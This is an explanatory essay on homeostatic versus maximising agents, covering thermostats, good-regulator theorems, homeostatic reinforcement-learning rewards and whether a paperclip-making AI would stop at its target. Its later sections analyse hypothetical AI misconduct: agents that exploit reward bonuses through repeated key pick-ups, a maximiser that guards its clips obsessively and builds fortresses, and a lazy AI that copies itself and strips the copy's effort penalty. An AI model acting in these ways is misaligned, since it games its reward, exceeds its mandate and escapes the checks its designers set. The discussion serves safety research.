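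A thermostat controls without selecting, because its current error determines the heater setting and it never compares alternatives. A chess program does both, since it plays each game once and can't take back a move, but chooses each move by examining many continuations. Demski's "control" is broader than Powers's feedback loop because it covers any system that acts step by step, including one that plans every step.

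A controller that searches for a plan uses a model to evaluate its options, but its success depends on what happens in the world. In chess the model is exact, but in other domains a plan can score well in the model and fail in the world. Demski therefore compares selection inside a controller to reading a map, and control to crossing the territory.

A system can be harmful without searching internally. One paper on learned optimisers reserved the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally, in order to exclude things like bottle caps, which keep water in without computing anything. Demski objects that this definition also excludes plants and any other controller that is far more capable than a thermostat but does not search. Such a system could push hard towards a harmful result, though not by planning to behave well until it was powerful enough to misbehave. Selection also produces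 many controllers, as when evolution shapes a reflex or a training algorithm adjusts the network that moves a robot.

The boundary between selection and control is blurry. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds seems to be doing selection, because earlier pulls never change the odds, but also control, because every losing pull costs money. Demski admits to still being confused and suggests that the two words may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. For homeostatic goals, the practical question is whether anything inside the machine compares plans, which is easier to answer.

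### Whether every controller maximises something

Every controller maximises some utility function, in the sense that we can assign a utility of 1 to exactly the sequence of actions it takes and 0 to every other sequence. People often argue from this that the distinctions above don't matter, but the same construction works for any system, including the creature twitching on the ground in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this observation to argue that theorems about consistent preferences don't by themselves show that advanced AI will pursue goals. AI Impacts accepts the observation but disputes his conclusion.

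"Maximises utility" has a strong sense and a weak one. In the strong sense, the system contains a utility function, predicts the outcome of each action and takes the action with the highest expected score. One can therefore expect it to exploit new opportunities whenever they score better. In the weak sense, an observer fits a utility function to the system's behaviour afterwards. This gives no basis for predicting what the system will do, because the observer would have fitted a different function if the system had behaved differently.

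The reply becomes more interesting if the observer may use only simple functions. Give each outcome a cost of

*G* × *e*² + *o*²

where *e* is the error and *o* the heater's output. The error is *r* − *d* − *o*, where *d* is again the temperature without heating. Setting the derivative of the cost with respect to *o* to zero gives *o* = *G* × (*r* − *d* − *o*), or *o* = *G* × *e*, which is the thermostat's own rule. With a gain of 50 and *d* at 10, the cost is 98.0 at the thermostat's output of 9.80, against 100 at an output of 10 and 131 at an output of 9. The thermostat thus settles exactly where a maximiser with this simple utility function would, and the gain measures how much squared error matters relative to squared effort.

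Suppose the machine could also close a window at a cost of 1, which would raise the unheated temperature from 10 to 15. The lowest achievable total cost would fall from 98.0 to 25.5. A system that computes with the cost function would close the window, while the thermostat would keep heating. The two had behaved identically until then, so nobody could have discovered the difference by studying their past behaviour.

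Control engineers study whether a given controller minimises some cost, a field called inverse optimality. According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), the field began when Rudolf Kalman asked whether every feedback rule that stabilises a linear system minimises some meaningful cost. In linear systems, that means a cost with one squared term for the system's state and another for effort. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives the conditions a feedback rule must meet, and not every rule meets them. For a single variable, one condition is that the output must never push the variable further from its target, so a thermostat with its wiring reversed fails. The claim that a controller minimises a quadratic cost is therefore worth testing, because it can be false, whereas no behaviour could refute the claim that it maximises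 some utility function.

### Whether control needs a model

A machine needs some prediction of what closing the window would do before it can decide whether to close it. One defender of control theory argued online that heating the room doesn't take the same kind of knowledge, because a good controller need not contain a model of the thing it controls, and that almost everyone new to the subject wrongly assumes it must.

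On this view, a model is a set of internal quantities that relate to one another as the corresponding things outside do. A thermostat contains nothing that represents the sunlight coming through the window or predicts the next hour. Its designer needed a model, if only to know that heaters warm rooms, but did not have to build one into the device. The same writer had made a simulated six-legged robot that uses 44 proportional controllers to walk over hilly ground and find food. People who watch it go round a hill tend to think it planned the route, although it has no information about the terrain ahead.

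Critics replied that the model is implicit. One argued that a thermostat has a model because its reading carries information about the room, but an ordinary thermometer carries the same information and controls nothing. Optimal control provides a better objection. For some standard problems, a simple linear controller performs as well as any possible system, even one that explicitly calculates probabilities, as if its gain had the right assumptions about disturbances built in. However, an observer can recover those assumptions only after deciding what the controller is for, because the same gain is consistent with many combinations of purpose and assumptions.

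Ashby, whom Powers blamed for psychologists' low opinion of feedback, took the opposite view. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that making a model is necessary. In their setting, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the same one always occurs.

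For the proof, suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes brings the room to 19 degrees and sometimes to 21. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever temperature is more common overall, so it isn't the best regulator. The best regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state. Several actions might lead to that outcome, but the simplest such regulator always takes the same one. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby's "model" is only this function. They concede that other regulators may do equally well without it, but call them "unnecessarily complex".

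Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model of a very complicated system. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a regulator that did the same thing in every state would also count. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Entropy doesn't depend on the target, so a device that reliably holds the room at 40 degrees scores as well as one that holds it at 20.

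The good regulator theorem is a poor fit for feedback. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* describes its standard example, in which the thermostat measures changes in the outside temperature. A household thermostat uses feedback, measuring the temperature of the room it heats. Conant and Ashby call feedback "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because the error has to occur before the correction. A cow does better when ice-cold air blows past it, because its skin senses the cold and its body responds in advance, so its brain gets warmer without cooling first. Conant and Ashby are right that feedback leaves some error, such as the fifth of a degree in the table. But a regulator that relies on anticipation has to sense each disturbance and respond by the right amount, and it will miss an open window that none of its sensors covers.

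Control theory has a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) treats as the modern counterpart of Conant and Ashby's idea. Under certain conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. The copy can be tiny. For a constant disturbance, it is a component that keeps a running total of past errors, which would remove the last fifth of a degree. For a regular daily cycle, it is an oscillator with a 24-hour period.

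Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, rescue the original claim that every good regulator has a model by changing what it means to have one. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable joint states, never leave it. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and within that set its switch is on only when the room is below 22. An observer can then ascribe to the "on" state the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs ascribed this way always update consistently as new readings arrive, so every good regulator has a model in this sense, with no further assumptions.

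The theorem covers so many systems because the model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer ascribes to it a single unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay in one, whereas the beliefs ascribed to a detective would change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, so they resemble utility in the weak sense. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) applies a similar test to beliefs and goals together by checking whether a system's physical behaviour is consistent with acting optimally on them. The theorem doesn't claim that anything inside a thermostat represents the room, so someone who denies that a thermostat contains a model can accept all of this.

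A thermostat has one task and stores no information, but some tasks require a substantial model. Wentworth shows that an optimal regulator needs one when it must store information before it learns which of many tasks it will face, and must store as little as possible. The stored information is then equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system.

Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that can achieve many different goals. Take an agent that can complete any sequence of up to *n* subgoals, with at least a fraction 1 − *δ* of the best possible chance of success. By giving it a series of either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues, an outsider can estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state of the world to another. The error in the estimate is at most

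√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For an event with even odds and a *δ* of 0.1, the limit is 0.24 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well on average even for agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and to those that can handle a narrower range of goals.

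Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. A thermostat is close to that case, but an AI system that can carry out long and varied tasks is not, even if all its goals are homeostatic. The proof doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. But a designer who hopes that a capable agent will leave the sun alone can't rely on the agent not knowing what else it could do.

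### Choosing between gambles

A thermostat never has to choose between gambles, because its only input is the present temperature. Suppose instead that a controller with a reference value of 20 degrees has to choose between two heating systems. One gives 17 degrees for certain, and the other gives 20 or 15 with equal probability. Subtraction gives an error for each possible temperature, but to compare the systems, the controller needs a single figure for the second, and there are several ways to calculate one.

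| Way of combining the errors | 17 for certain | 20 or 15 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 3 | 2.5 | 20 or 15 |
| Average squared error | 9 | 12.5 | 17 for certain |
| Error of the average temperature | 3 | 2.5 | 20 or 15 |

The reference value is the same in each row, so it doesn't determine the choice. The designer has to add a rule for comparing distributions of outcomes. A rule that scores each outcome and takes the probability-weighted average of the scores, as the first two do, is an expected utility calculation.

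Averaging the temperatures first avoids this but creates another problem. An even chance of 10 or 30 degrees averages exactly 20, so it gets a perfect score under this rule. The controller would therefore prefer a coin toss between a cold room and a hot one to having either for certain, even though it rates the two rooms as equally bad. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern rule out preferences like this.

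If outcomes are scored by the controller's own output, a larger error gets a higher score only until the output reaches its limit. With a gain of 50 and a limit of 50, the heater runs at full power for any error above one degree, so rooms at 17, 15 and −100 degrees would all score the same. Averaging these scores gives a bounded utility function whose bound depends on the size of the heater, which is an odd basis for a decision.

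The 2015 discussion sketched a design for a controller that handles gambles. It would simulate a plan, store the expected distribution of outcomes as its reference, then simulate another plan and switch if the new one was better. Such a controller could start acting on a mediocre plan at once and drop it later, which is useful when there isn't time to find a better plan first. It would also tend to stick with whichever plan came first when no other was clearly better. But as its proposer acknowledged, the controller needs a mathematical function that ranks the two distributions to determine whether a new plan is better, and that function plays the role of a utility function.

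A designer can build a thermostat without a function that ranks outcomes by settling every trade-off in advance. That is much harder for an agent that must act under uncertainty in situations its designer never considered. If the agent simulates plans and picks the one whose possible results rank highest, it is maximising in the strong sense, even if its goal is to hold a temperature of 20 degrees and simple feedback loops carry out the plan.

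## Turning reference values into rewards for learning agents

An engineer can build a reference value into a thermostat, but a learning agent acquires its behaviour through training. In reinforcement learning, training shapes that behaviour to earn as much total reward as possible. A reward that arrives *t* steps later usually counts for only *γ*ᵗ of its value, where the discount factor *γ* is a number such as 0.99. To train such an agent to hold something steady, a designer has to turn the reference value into a reward. The designer can reward the agent for getting closer to the reference value, or penalise it at every step for being away from it.

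### Paying for relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed paying for progress. They are neuroscientists who wanted to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies, and they built on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory from 1943 that rewards work by reducing a drive. Their drive, *D*, measures how far the body is from its reference values:

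*D* = (Σ |*r*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the present level of a variable such as water or temperature, *r*ᵢ is its reference value, and the exponents *n* and *m* set the shape of the curve. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that *D* is the ordinary straight-line distance when both exponents are 2. The reward for an action is the amount by which *D* falls.

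Take an animal with one need, water, and a reference value of 10. Its drive is simply its distance from 10.

| Event | Water level | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 | |
| Drinks | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs about | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Drinks | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The rewards add up to 6, which is the starting drive of 6 minus the final drive of 0. Without discounting, the total is always the starting drive minus the final drive, because the drives in between cancel out: (6 − 3) + (3 − 5) + (5 − 0). The animal lost 2 points by running, and 2 of the 5 points for the last drink only made up for that loss. It therefore gains nothing by creating a need and then meeting it. If the animal instead received a point for every drink, it could earn unlimited points by running about to make itself thirsty.

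With discounting, an agent that deliberately makes itself thirsty and then drinks loses a little reward. When *γ* is 0.99, a reward of −2 now and 2 a step later has a discounted sum of −0.02. Metoyer (2026) proves in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that total reward cannot exceed the starting drive, whatever the agent does, with or without discounting.

Keramati and Gutkin's central result comes from the same cancellation. If *D*₀ is the starting drive and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the drives after each step, an animal that ends at its reference values collects a discounted total of

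*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*) × (*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

The animal cannot change *D*₀, so it gets the most reward by making the sum in brackets as small as possible. Maximising reward is therefore the same task as minimising the discounted distance from the reference values.

Without discounting, 1 − *γ* is zero and the sum in brackets drops out. The agent is then indifferent between removing a drive of 6 at once and after 100 steps, since its total reward is 6 either way. When *γ* is 0.99, the delay cuts the reward to 2.2. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount the future to remain stable, but this conclusion depends on rewarding the agent for the fall in drive. If the designer instead subtracts the current drive from the agent's reward at every step, 100 steps at a drive of 6 reduce the total reward by 600, even without discounting.

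The formula also shows that, with discounting, the two methods rank behaviours in the same way. Rewarding a reduction in drive is equivalent to penalising a fraction 1 − *γ* of the drive at every step, apart from the fixed amount *D*₀. The practical difference is that the agent is rewarded for progress immediately, which can make learning easier. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its reference value and moved one unit at a time. It never strayed more than 40 units away in a million trials, because each step in the wrong direction was penalised immediately. This protection relies on small steps, so it would not help an agent whose first mistake could be fatal.

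### When the sums don't add up

Designers often add bonuses to help an agent learn, and these can undo the cancellation. Suppose the drive is the squared distance from the reference value and each drink of one unit earns a bonus of 4. An agent at its reference value of 10 loses 1 point by drinking another unit but gains 4, so it drinks. It loses 3 points on the next unit and drinks that too, but it would lose 5 on the one after, so it stops at 12. In general, a bonus of *T* for a serving of size *K* has the same effect on consumption as raising the reference value by *T*/(2*K*), so even a small bonus moves the target. Keramati and Gutkin used this effect to model overeating of very tasty food.

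Even when the rewards add up correctly, the agent may not learn the behaviour that brings the most reward. Metoyer trained agents in a small grid where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received a reward for reaching the goal, but they also had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. These needs grew at every step, and the agents received a reward for relieving them.

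Some of the agents learned to keep dropping the key and picking it up again. None of 20 training runs ended this way when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. The habit relieved one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum. When Metoyer examined agents trained at 1/20, their total reward from needs was negative, and on each of 200 layouts a route to the goal would have earned them more.

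The habit depended on the training algorithm's routine rescaling of its estimates of how good each action was. When Metoyer switched this off, no agent trained on the homeostatic reward ended up repeating the cycle. Agents that received a fixed bonus for each event ended up repeating it in all 20 runs, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. In a second task, agents with the homeostatic reward picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them later stopped. The cap on reward thus removes the incentive for such cycles, but a learner can still get stuck in one.

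### Squared errors and balance

Pihlakas's proposal charges the agent for being away from its targets:

reward = −Σ *w*ᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The weight *w*ᵢ sets the importance of objective *i*. Suppose an agent has 10 units to allocate between two objectives, each with a weight of 1, a target of 10 and a starting value of 0. The table compares this formula with two simpler rules.

| Rule | 10 units to one, 0 to the other | 5 units to each |
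|---|---|---|
| Sum of the amounts | 10 | 10 |
| Minus the sum of the distances from target | −10 | −10 |
| Minus the sum of the squared distances | −100 | −50 |

Only the squared rule favours the even split. The rule with plain distances also has a target for each objective, but it rewards the agent just as much for neglecting one of them completely, so the balance comes from the squaring, not from the targets alone.

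This is because squaring the distance makes each further unit towards the target worth less than the one before. With a target of 10, an objective that rises from 0 to 1 cuts its squared distance from 100 to 81, a gain of 19.

| Unit added to one objective | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 9th | 10th | 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward | 19 | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

After giving one unit to the first objective, the agent gains more from giving the next unit to the second objective (19) than to the first again (17). It keeps switching to whichever is further behind, and ends with five units in each. An eleventh unit given to the same objective would have a negative value, which makes the objective homeostatic.

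A curve is concave if each further unit adds less than the last. When a reward is a sum of concave curves, moving a unit from a well-served objective to a neglected one usually raises the total. When it is a sum of straight lines, every unit of an objective is worth the same, so there is no reason to spread units across objectives. For example, if an agent has 10 units to divide between two objectives and the first one's weight rises from 1 to 1.1, an agent that maximises the weighted sum of amounts spends all 10 on the first. An agent that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors divides them 5.24 to 4.76. Small errors in the weights therefore do much less harm when the curves are concave.

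A concave reward can still be open-ended, because diminishing returns lead the agent to balance the two amounts but not to stop increasing them. If the reward is the sum of their logarithms, the agent again splits 10 units evenly. With 1,000 units, it uses all of them, 500 on each, whereas the agent with squared errors uses 20 and leaves the other 980 unused.

This matters because Pihlakas wants agents to have both kinds of objective, with logarithmic curves for things like money. Suppose an agent has savings of 100 and a need that is 10 units short. The next unit is worth 19 if it goes to the need and about 0.01 if it goes to savings, so the agent meets the need first. Once it has met all its needs, the only gain left is that 0.01 from saving, so it keeps saving and has no reason to become idle, however many of its other goals are satiable.

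Squaring also makes the units of measurement matter. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) tested several curves in four small grid worlds, where agents received a reward for a task and a separate penalty for damage. One version subtracted the square of the damage from the plain task reward. In a world where the agent could push a box irreversibly into a corner or take a longer route that left it movable, this version averaged −15.4 points during training. An older method, which puts avoiding damage first up to a fixed threshold, averaged 10.9.

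When Smith and colleagues multiplied the damage measure by 10, the squared version's average rose to 10.8. The scaling multiplied the square of the measure by 100, so a penalty that had been too weak to matter became decisive. The best curve overall was logarithmic for gains and exponential for losses, but no curve was best in every world. By the end of training, the best of the new curves and the threshold method performed about equally well, so the choice between them mainly affected how many mistakes the agents made while learning.

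### One learner or one for each need

Keramati and Gutkin's drive can make needs compete more strongly than a sum of squares does. They set *n* higher than *m* to reproduce how one urgent need suppresses interest in others, as when hunger reduces sexual behaviour. Let *n* be 4 and *m* be 2, so that the drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers. If an animal is 2 units short of food and has no other need, a meal that fills the gap lowers the drive from 4 to 0. If it is also 3 units short of water, the same meal lowers the drive only from 9.85 to 9. With a sum of squares, the meal would lower the drive by 4 in both cases.

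*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) used these exponents to compare two ways of building an agent with four needs. The agent moved around a grid containing four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its internal level of each resource rose when it stood where that resource was plentiful and otherwise slowly fell. All four levels started at 0.5 and had a reference value of 5. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its reserves ran down.

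One design was a single neural network that learned from the combined drive. The other had a separate network, or module, for each of the four needs. Each module learned only from its own need and estimated how much future reward each move would bring. The agent added the four estimates for each move and took the move with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

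The modular agent reached its reference values sooner, while the single network overshot them at first. The single network improved when Dulberg and colleagues made it act partly at random for longer at the start, up to 10,000 steps, but the modular agent did at least as well with almost no random moves. The researchers suggest that the modules explore for one another, so that when the thirst module leads the agent to water, the hunger module learns about a part of the grid it would not have visited.

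Halfway through each agent's life, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of its internal levels at 20, far above anything it had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three needs near their reference values, but in the single-network agent they drifted and did not clearly recover. The drive formula may explain much of this difference, which would weaken the result as evidence for modules.

A level fixed at 20 is 15 units from its reference value, and 15⁴ is 50,625. With that number under the square root, bringing another need from 1 unit away to its reference value lowers the drive from 225.002 to 225, a reward of only 0.002. A module that controls only that need receives the full reward of 1. The single network therefore lost nearly all its reward for controlling the three needs it could still affect. A fairer comparison would use the sum of the squared errors as the single network's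 drive, since the four modules' drives add up to that sum.

A later paper by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped better with changing environments and with more needs. All these experiments are simulations of simple worlds. But the arithmetic of the stuck level applies beyond them, and any agent with this kind of drive may neglect its attainable goals if one target is far out of reach.

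### Including someone else's needs

An agent that has enough may leave resources for others without helping them. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether homeostatic agents would help, using a simulation based on experiments in which monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, could eat food or pass it to a partner that had no other way to get any. Each agent's energy was either high or low. An agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and only food could restore its energy. The episode ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

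In some runs, the possessor's drive depended only on its own energy. In others, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's. They also varied whether the possessor could observe the partner's energy.

Without the coupling, the possessor rarely passed food, even when it could see that its partner was starving. With the coupling, both agents survived for long periods. A coupled possessor that could not see its partner's state passed food very often, as a precaution. When a coupled possessor could see its partner's state, it was more likely to pass food if the partner's energy was low.

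The sizes of the rewards explain the change. An agent's drive is about 2.94 higher when its energy is low. If the possessor's energy is high and it passes food instead of eating, it has a 10% chance of that increase, which raises its drive by 0.29 on average. A coupled possessor gains half of 2.94, or 1.47, when it feeds a partner whose energy is low, while an uncoupled one gains nothing.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger environments, where agents had to carry food to their partners. In a further test, the possessor could see only an outward expression of its partner's state, similar to a facial expression. The possessor learned how its own expressions related to its own energy and used this to interpret its partner's. In the environment where food had to travel along a row of five positions, possessors that could read their partners lasted about 350 steps if they were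 not coupled to them and 2,600 to 2,800 if they were.

One useful effect of the homeostatic reward is that feeding a partner who has had enough brings no gain. But the possessor's willingness to help came entirely from the term for the partner's drive, which the designers added and weighted. Without that term, the possessor let its partner starve, even though its own goal was fully satiable.

### What training still maximises

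Standard training still maximises whichever of these rewards a designer chooses. The goal is to keep a variable near a reference value, as Powers described, but the agent need not be a controller in his sense, because training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward over time. That may include acting when there is no error.

Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1980 experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, just after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the experimenters then gave the cue without the ethanol, the rats' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent that earned rewards for reducing its drive learned to do the same.

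A loop that responds only to the current error would do nothing when the cue appears, because the temperature is still normal. Powers's hierarchy could produce the response if a higher loop raised the reference value for temperature at the cue, but that loop would first have to learn what the cue meant. The learning agent warms up without changing the reference value, because a small error now prevents a larger one later.

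Yoshida and colleagues describe the same trade-off in fever, which pushes body temperature away from its usual level but helps to clear an infection. They note that if an agent knew exactly how its body and surroundings worked, finding the best behaviour would be an optimal control problem, with the drive as the quantity to minimise. Such an agent could compare long sequences of actions and choose one that increased the drive for a while.

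The discount factor affects how far ahead it is worth looking. Dulberg and colleagues used 0.5, which had given their single network its best results. A reward ten steps away then counts for about a thousandth of its value, so the agent has little reason to look beyond its next few moves. Metoyer used 0.99, as did Yoshida and Man, and at that setting the same reward keeps 90% of its value. Even with identical reference values, the agent with the lower discount factor behaves much more like a thermostat.

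A designer could also put a controller above the learner. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on motivation in the brain, describes a control loop that raises and lowers the weight of different objectives as the body's needs change. The loop responds to current errors, as Powers's systems do, but a standard reinforcement learner beneath it would still maximise the reward produced by the current weights.

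## Whether an agent that plans will stop at its target

A thermostat does nothing when its error is zero. An agent that plans also considers future errors, and it can usually find an action that would make them less likely. This is the main objection to the claim that an agent told to make 100 paperclips will make them and then stop. For a maximiser, a higher probability of having 100 clips is better, and no amount of checking raises that probability to 1.

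### What certainty is worth

Suppose the agent's utility is minus the squared distance from 100 clips, and that someone will count the clips once, in five years' time. The agent has put what it believes are 100 clips in a store. There is a 1% chance that it miscounted by one, and a 1-in-100,000 chance that it will lose the whole store before the final count. The expected costs are:

miscount: 0.01 × 1² = 0.01

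total loss: 0.00001 × 100² = 0.1

The total loss therefore matters ten times as much as the miscount, even though it is far less likely. With plain distances instead of squares, the miscount would still count for 0.01, but the total loss for only 0.001. Pihlakas squares the errors to keep an agent's needs in balance, but here squaring also makes protection against a rare, large loss worth a hundred times as much.

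These gains are small, but a maximiser takes any gain it can get without giving anything up. An agent that wants as many clips as possible could spend its time making more instead of guarding those it has, but an agent that wants exactly 100 has nothing else to do once it has them. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) writes in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a maximiser with bounded utility would "obsessively count the ones it has already".

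The agent has more to lose if the reward formula penalises its errors at every step, as Pihlakas's does. If each step is a day, the agent loses 3.65 million points when a store stays empty for a year, so a 1-in-100,000 chance of that is an expected loss of 36.5 points.

### Effort, tolerance and deadlines

A designer can try to make further protection not worth the effort for the agent. In the earlier example of a single count in five years, suppose the agent can take four precautions, one after another. For simplicity, we ignore anything that might go wrong while it works.

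| Precaution | Hours of work | Effect | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount the clips | 2 | Removes the 1% chance of being off by one | 0.01 |
| Lock the store | 1 | Cuts the chance of total loss to 1 in a million | 0.09 |
| Build a wall | 100 | Cuts it to 1 in 10 million | 0.009 |
| Build a fortress | 10,000 | Cuts it to 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

With nothing else in its utility function, the agent takes all four precautions and looks for a fifth.

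Suppose the agent now loses 0.01 points for every hour of work. The penalty for fitting the lock is 0.01 and the gain is 0.09, so the agent fits it. The penalties for the recount (0.02), the wall (1) and the fortress (100) are all larger than the gains, so the agent skips them. An effort penalty stops laborious precautions, but it doesn't stop an easy action with drastic effects.

If the target is instead a tolerance band, such as any count from 95 to 105, being off by one doesn't matter and the recount is pointless. But an empty store is far outside the band, so without a penalty for effort the agent still builds the fortress.

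A deadline rules out long projects. If the count is 12 hours away, the agent can't finish the wall or the fortress in time, but it will still recount the clips and lock the store. Locking the store helps much less than before, because little can go wrong in 12 hours, but when effort carries no penalty, any gain is enough reason to do it.

The three limits work much better together. If the risk of total loss is the same in every hour of the five years, the 12 hours before the new deadline account for only about 0.00003 of the expected loss. The band makes a miscount irrelevant, and even the lock takes 0.01 in effort, which is more than it could save, so the agent leaves the clips alone. A planning maximiser can therefore stop at its target, though the target alone doesn't make it stop.

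This calculation also assumes that the agent has already made its clips. If its store is empty, it stands to lose 10,000 points, and at 0.01 points an hour it would work up to a million hours to avoid that. It doesn't have that much time before the deadline, so it has a reason to look for faster machines or more helpers.

### Delegating to a tireless copy

One reader who replied to Pihlakas's January post described an easy way around a penalty on effort. The reader imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and nothing else, but finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It is too lazy to build a fortress, but it can rent a server, copy its code and delete the part that makes the copy lazy. The copy then works tirelessly to make the 100 clips more secure. The reader compared this to a person who takes a stimulant because they can't concentrate well enough to hold down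 a desk job.

In the example where the count happens in five years and the only penalty is for effort, suppose launching a copy takes one hour and the copy then takes all four precautions, including fitting the lock. The original agent loses 0.01 for the effort and gains 0.11. If it spent that hour fitting the lock itself, it would gain only 0.09. The lazy agent therefore prefers to launch the copy.

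Pihlakas agreed that this could plausibly happen, and added that people might build a strong optimiser for the same reason. But he disputed several of the reader's assumptions, beginning with the claim that delegating carries almost no penalty. The numbers partly support him, since delegating beats fitting the lock by only 0.02 points. If launching a copy took more than three hours, the agent would fit the lock and stop there. When a satiable goal is nearly met, so little is left to gain that a small penalty can prevent an extreme action.

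But copying software may take only minutes. A designer could also penalise the original for the copy's work, for a total of about 101 points, which would make delegation a very poor choice. The agent would then need a definition of delegation that covers a copy, a newly written program, a hired company and a person it has talked into helping. Any form of help that the definition missed would again carry no penalty.

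Pihlakas also objected that no powerful agent should have a single objective. The reader had already suggested an answer, that the agent can eat lunch while its copy builds the fortress. The copy's work takes none of the agent's own time, so it doesn't compete with the agent's other needs for that time. Other objectives do help if the fortress would harm one of them. Pushing any other need one unit out of range would incur a squared penalty of 1, far more than the gain of 0.11. But there would be no such penalty if the fortress harmed only things missing from the agent's list of needs.

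Pihlakas added that a properly designed copy would recognise that walls bring diminishing returns and turn to other work. Returns in the table already fall by a factor of about ten at each step from the lock onwards. Despite this, a copy that has no penalty for effort still builds everything unless it has other work to do.

The argument from responsibility is weaker. Pihlakas wrote that the main agent is accountable for whatever its sub-agent does, and that creating sub-agents that get out of control is legally unacceptable. Liability deters people because they dislike the penalties. It would deter an AI only if its objective took the penalties into account and the AI expected someone to discover the harm and trace it to its source.

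Pihlakas's most persuasive reply is that the number of clips need not stay at 100, because whoever ordered them will probably take them away, leaving the agent nothing to guard. This has the same effect as a deadline. Under all three limits from the previous example, the agent would gain about 0.00003 points and lose 0.01 by launching a copy, so it wouldn't do it. But the reply replaces the goal of holding a quantity steady with a task that ends. Regulating body temperature or the voltage of a power grid has no such end point, so the objection still applies to the goals that most resemble homeostasis in living things.

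Another reader avoided the problem of delegation by endorsing the design only for roughly human-level agents that don't make many copies of themselves. The same reader wanted treaties to stop AI from moving quickly past human level, which is consistent, because a design that is safe only for such agents needs something else to keep AI within those limits.

Limiting capability has some formal support. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. In their model, a designer gives the agent an imperfect proxy. The agent learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

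They define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen reward could change the world beyond recognition. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two robots' levels of performance.

Under the paper's conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies more information about what they want than is practical. A homeostatic objective that scores only outcomes is of this kind. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

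However, many outcomes can satisfy a satiable goal equally well, so the agent's behaviour depends heavily on how it chooses among them. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent breaks ties using a fixed list of possible outcome distributions, without regard to effort. An agent that broke ties by doing as little as possible might behave very differently.

### Acceptable risk

The agent described so far takes every gain that outweighs its downsides. One critic of homeostatic agents argued online that the only alternative is a weak agent. The critic's reasoning was that an agent that works to reduce its chances of being pushed off balance is in effect a maximiser, while one that only corrects errors after they occur can't achieve much. A defender replied that an agent could predict its future readings and act only when the prediction fell outside acceptable limits. Such an agent would reduce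 a risk to an acceptable level and then stop.

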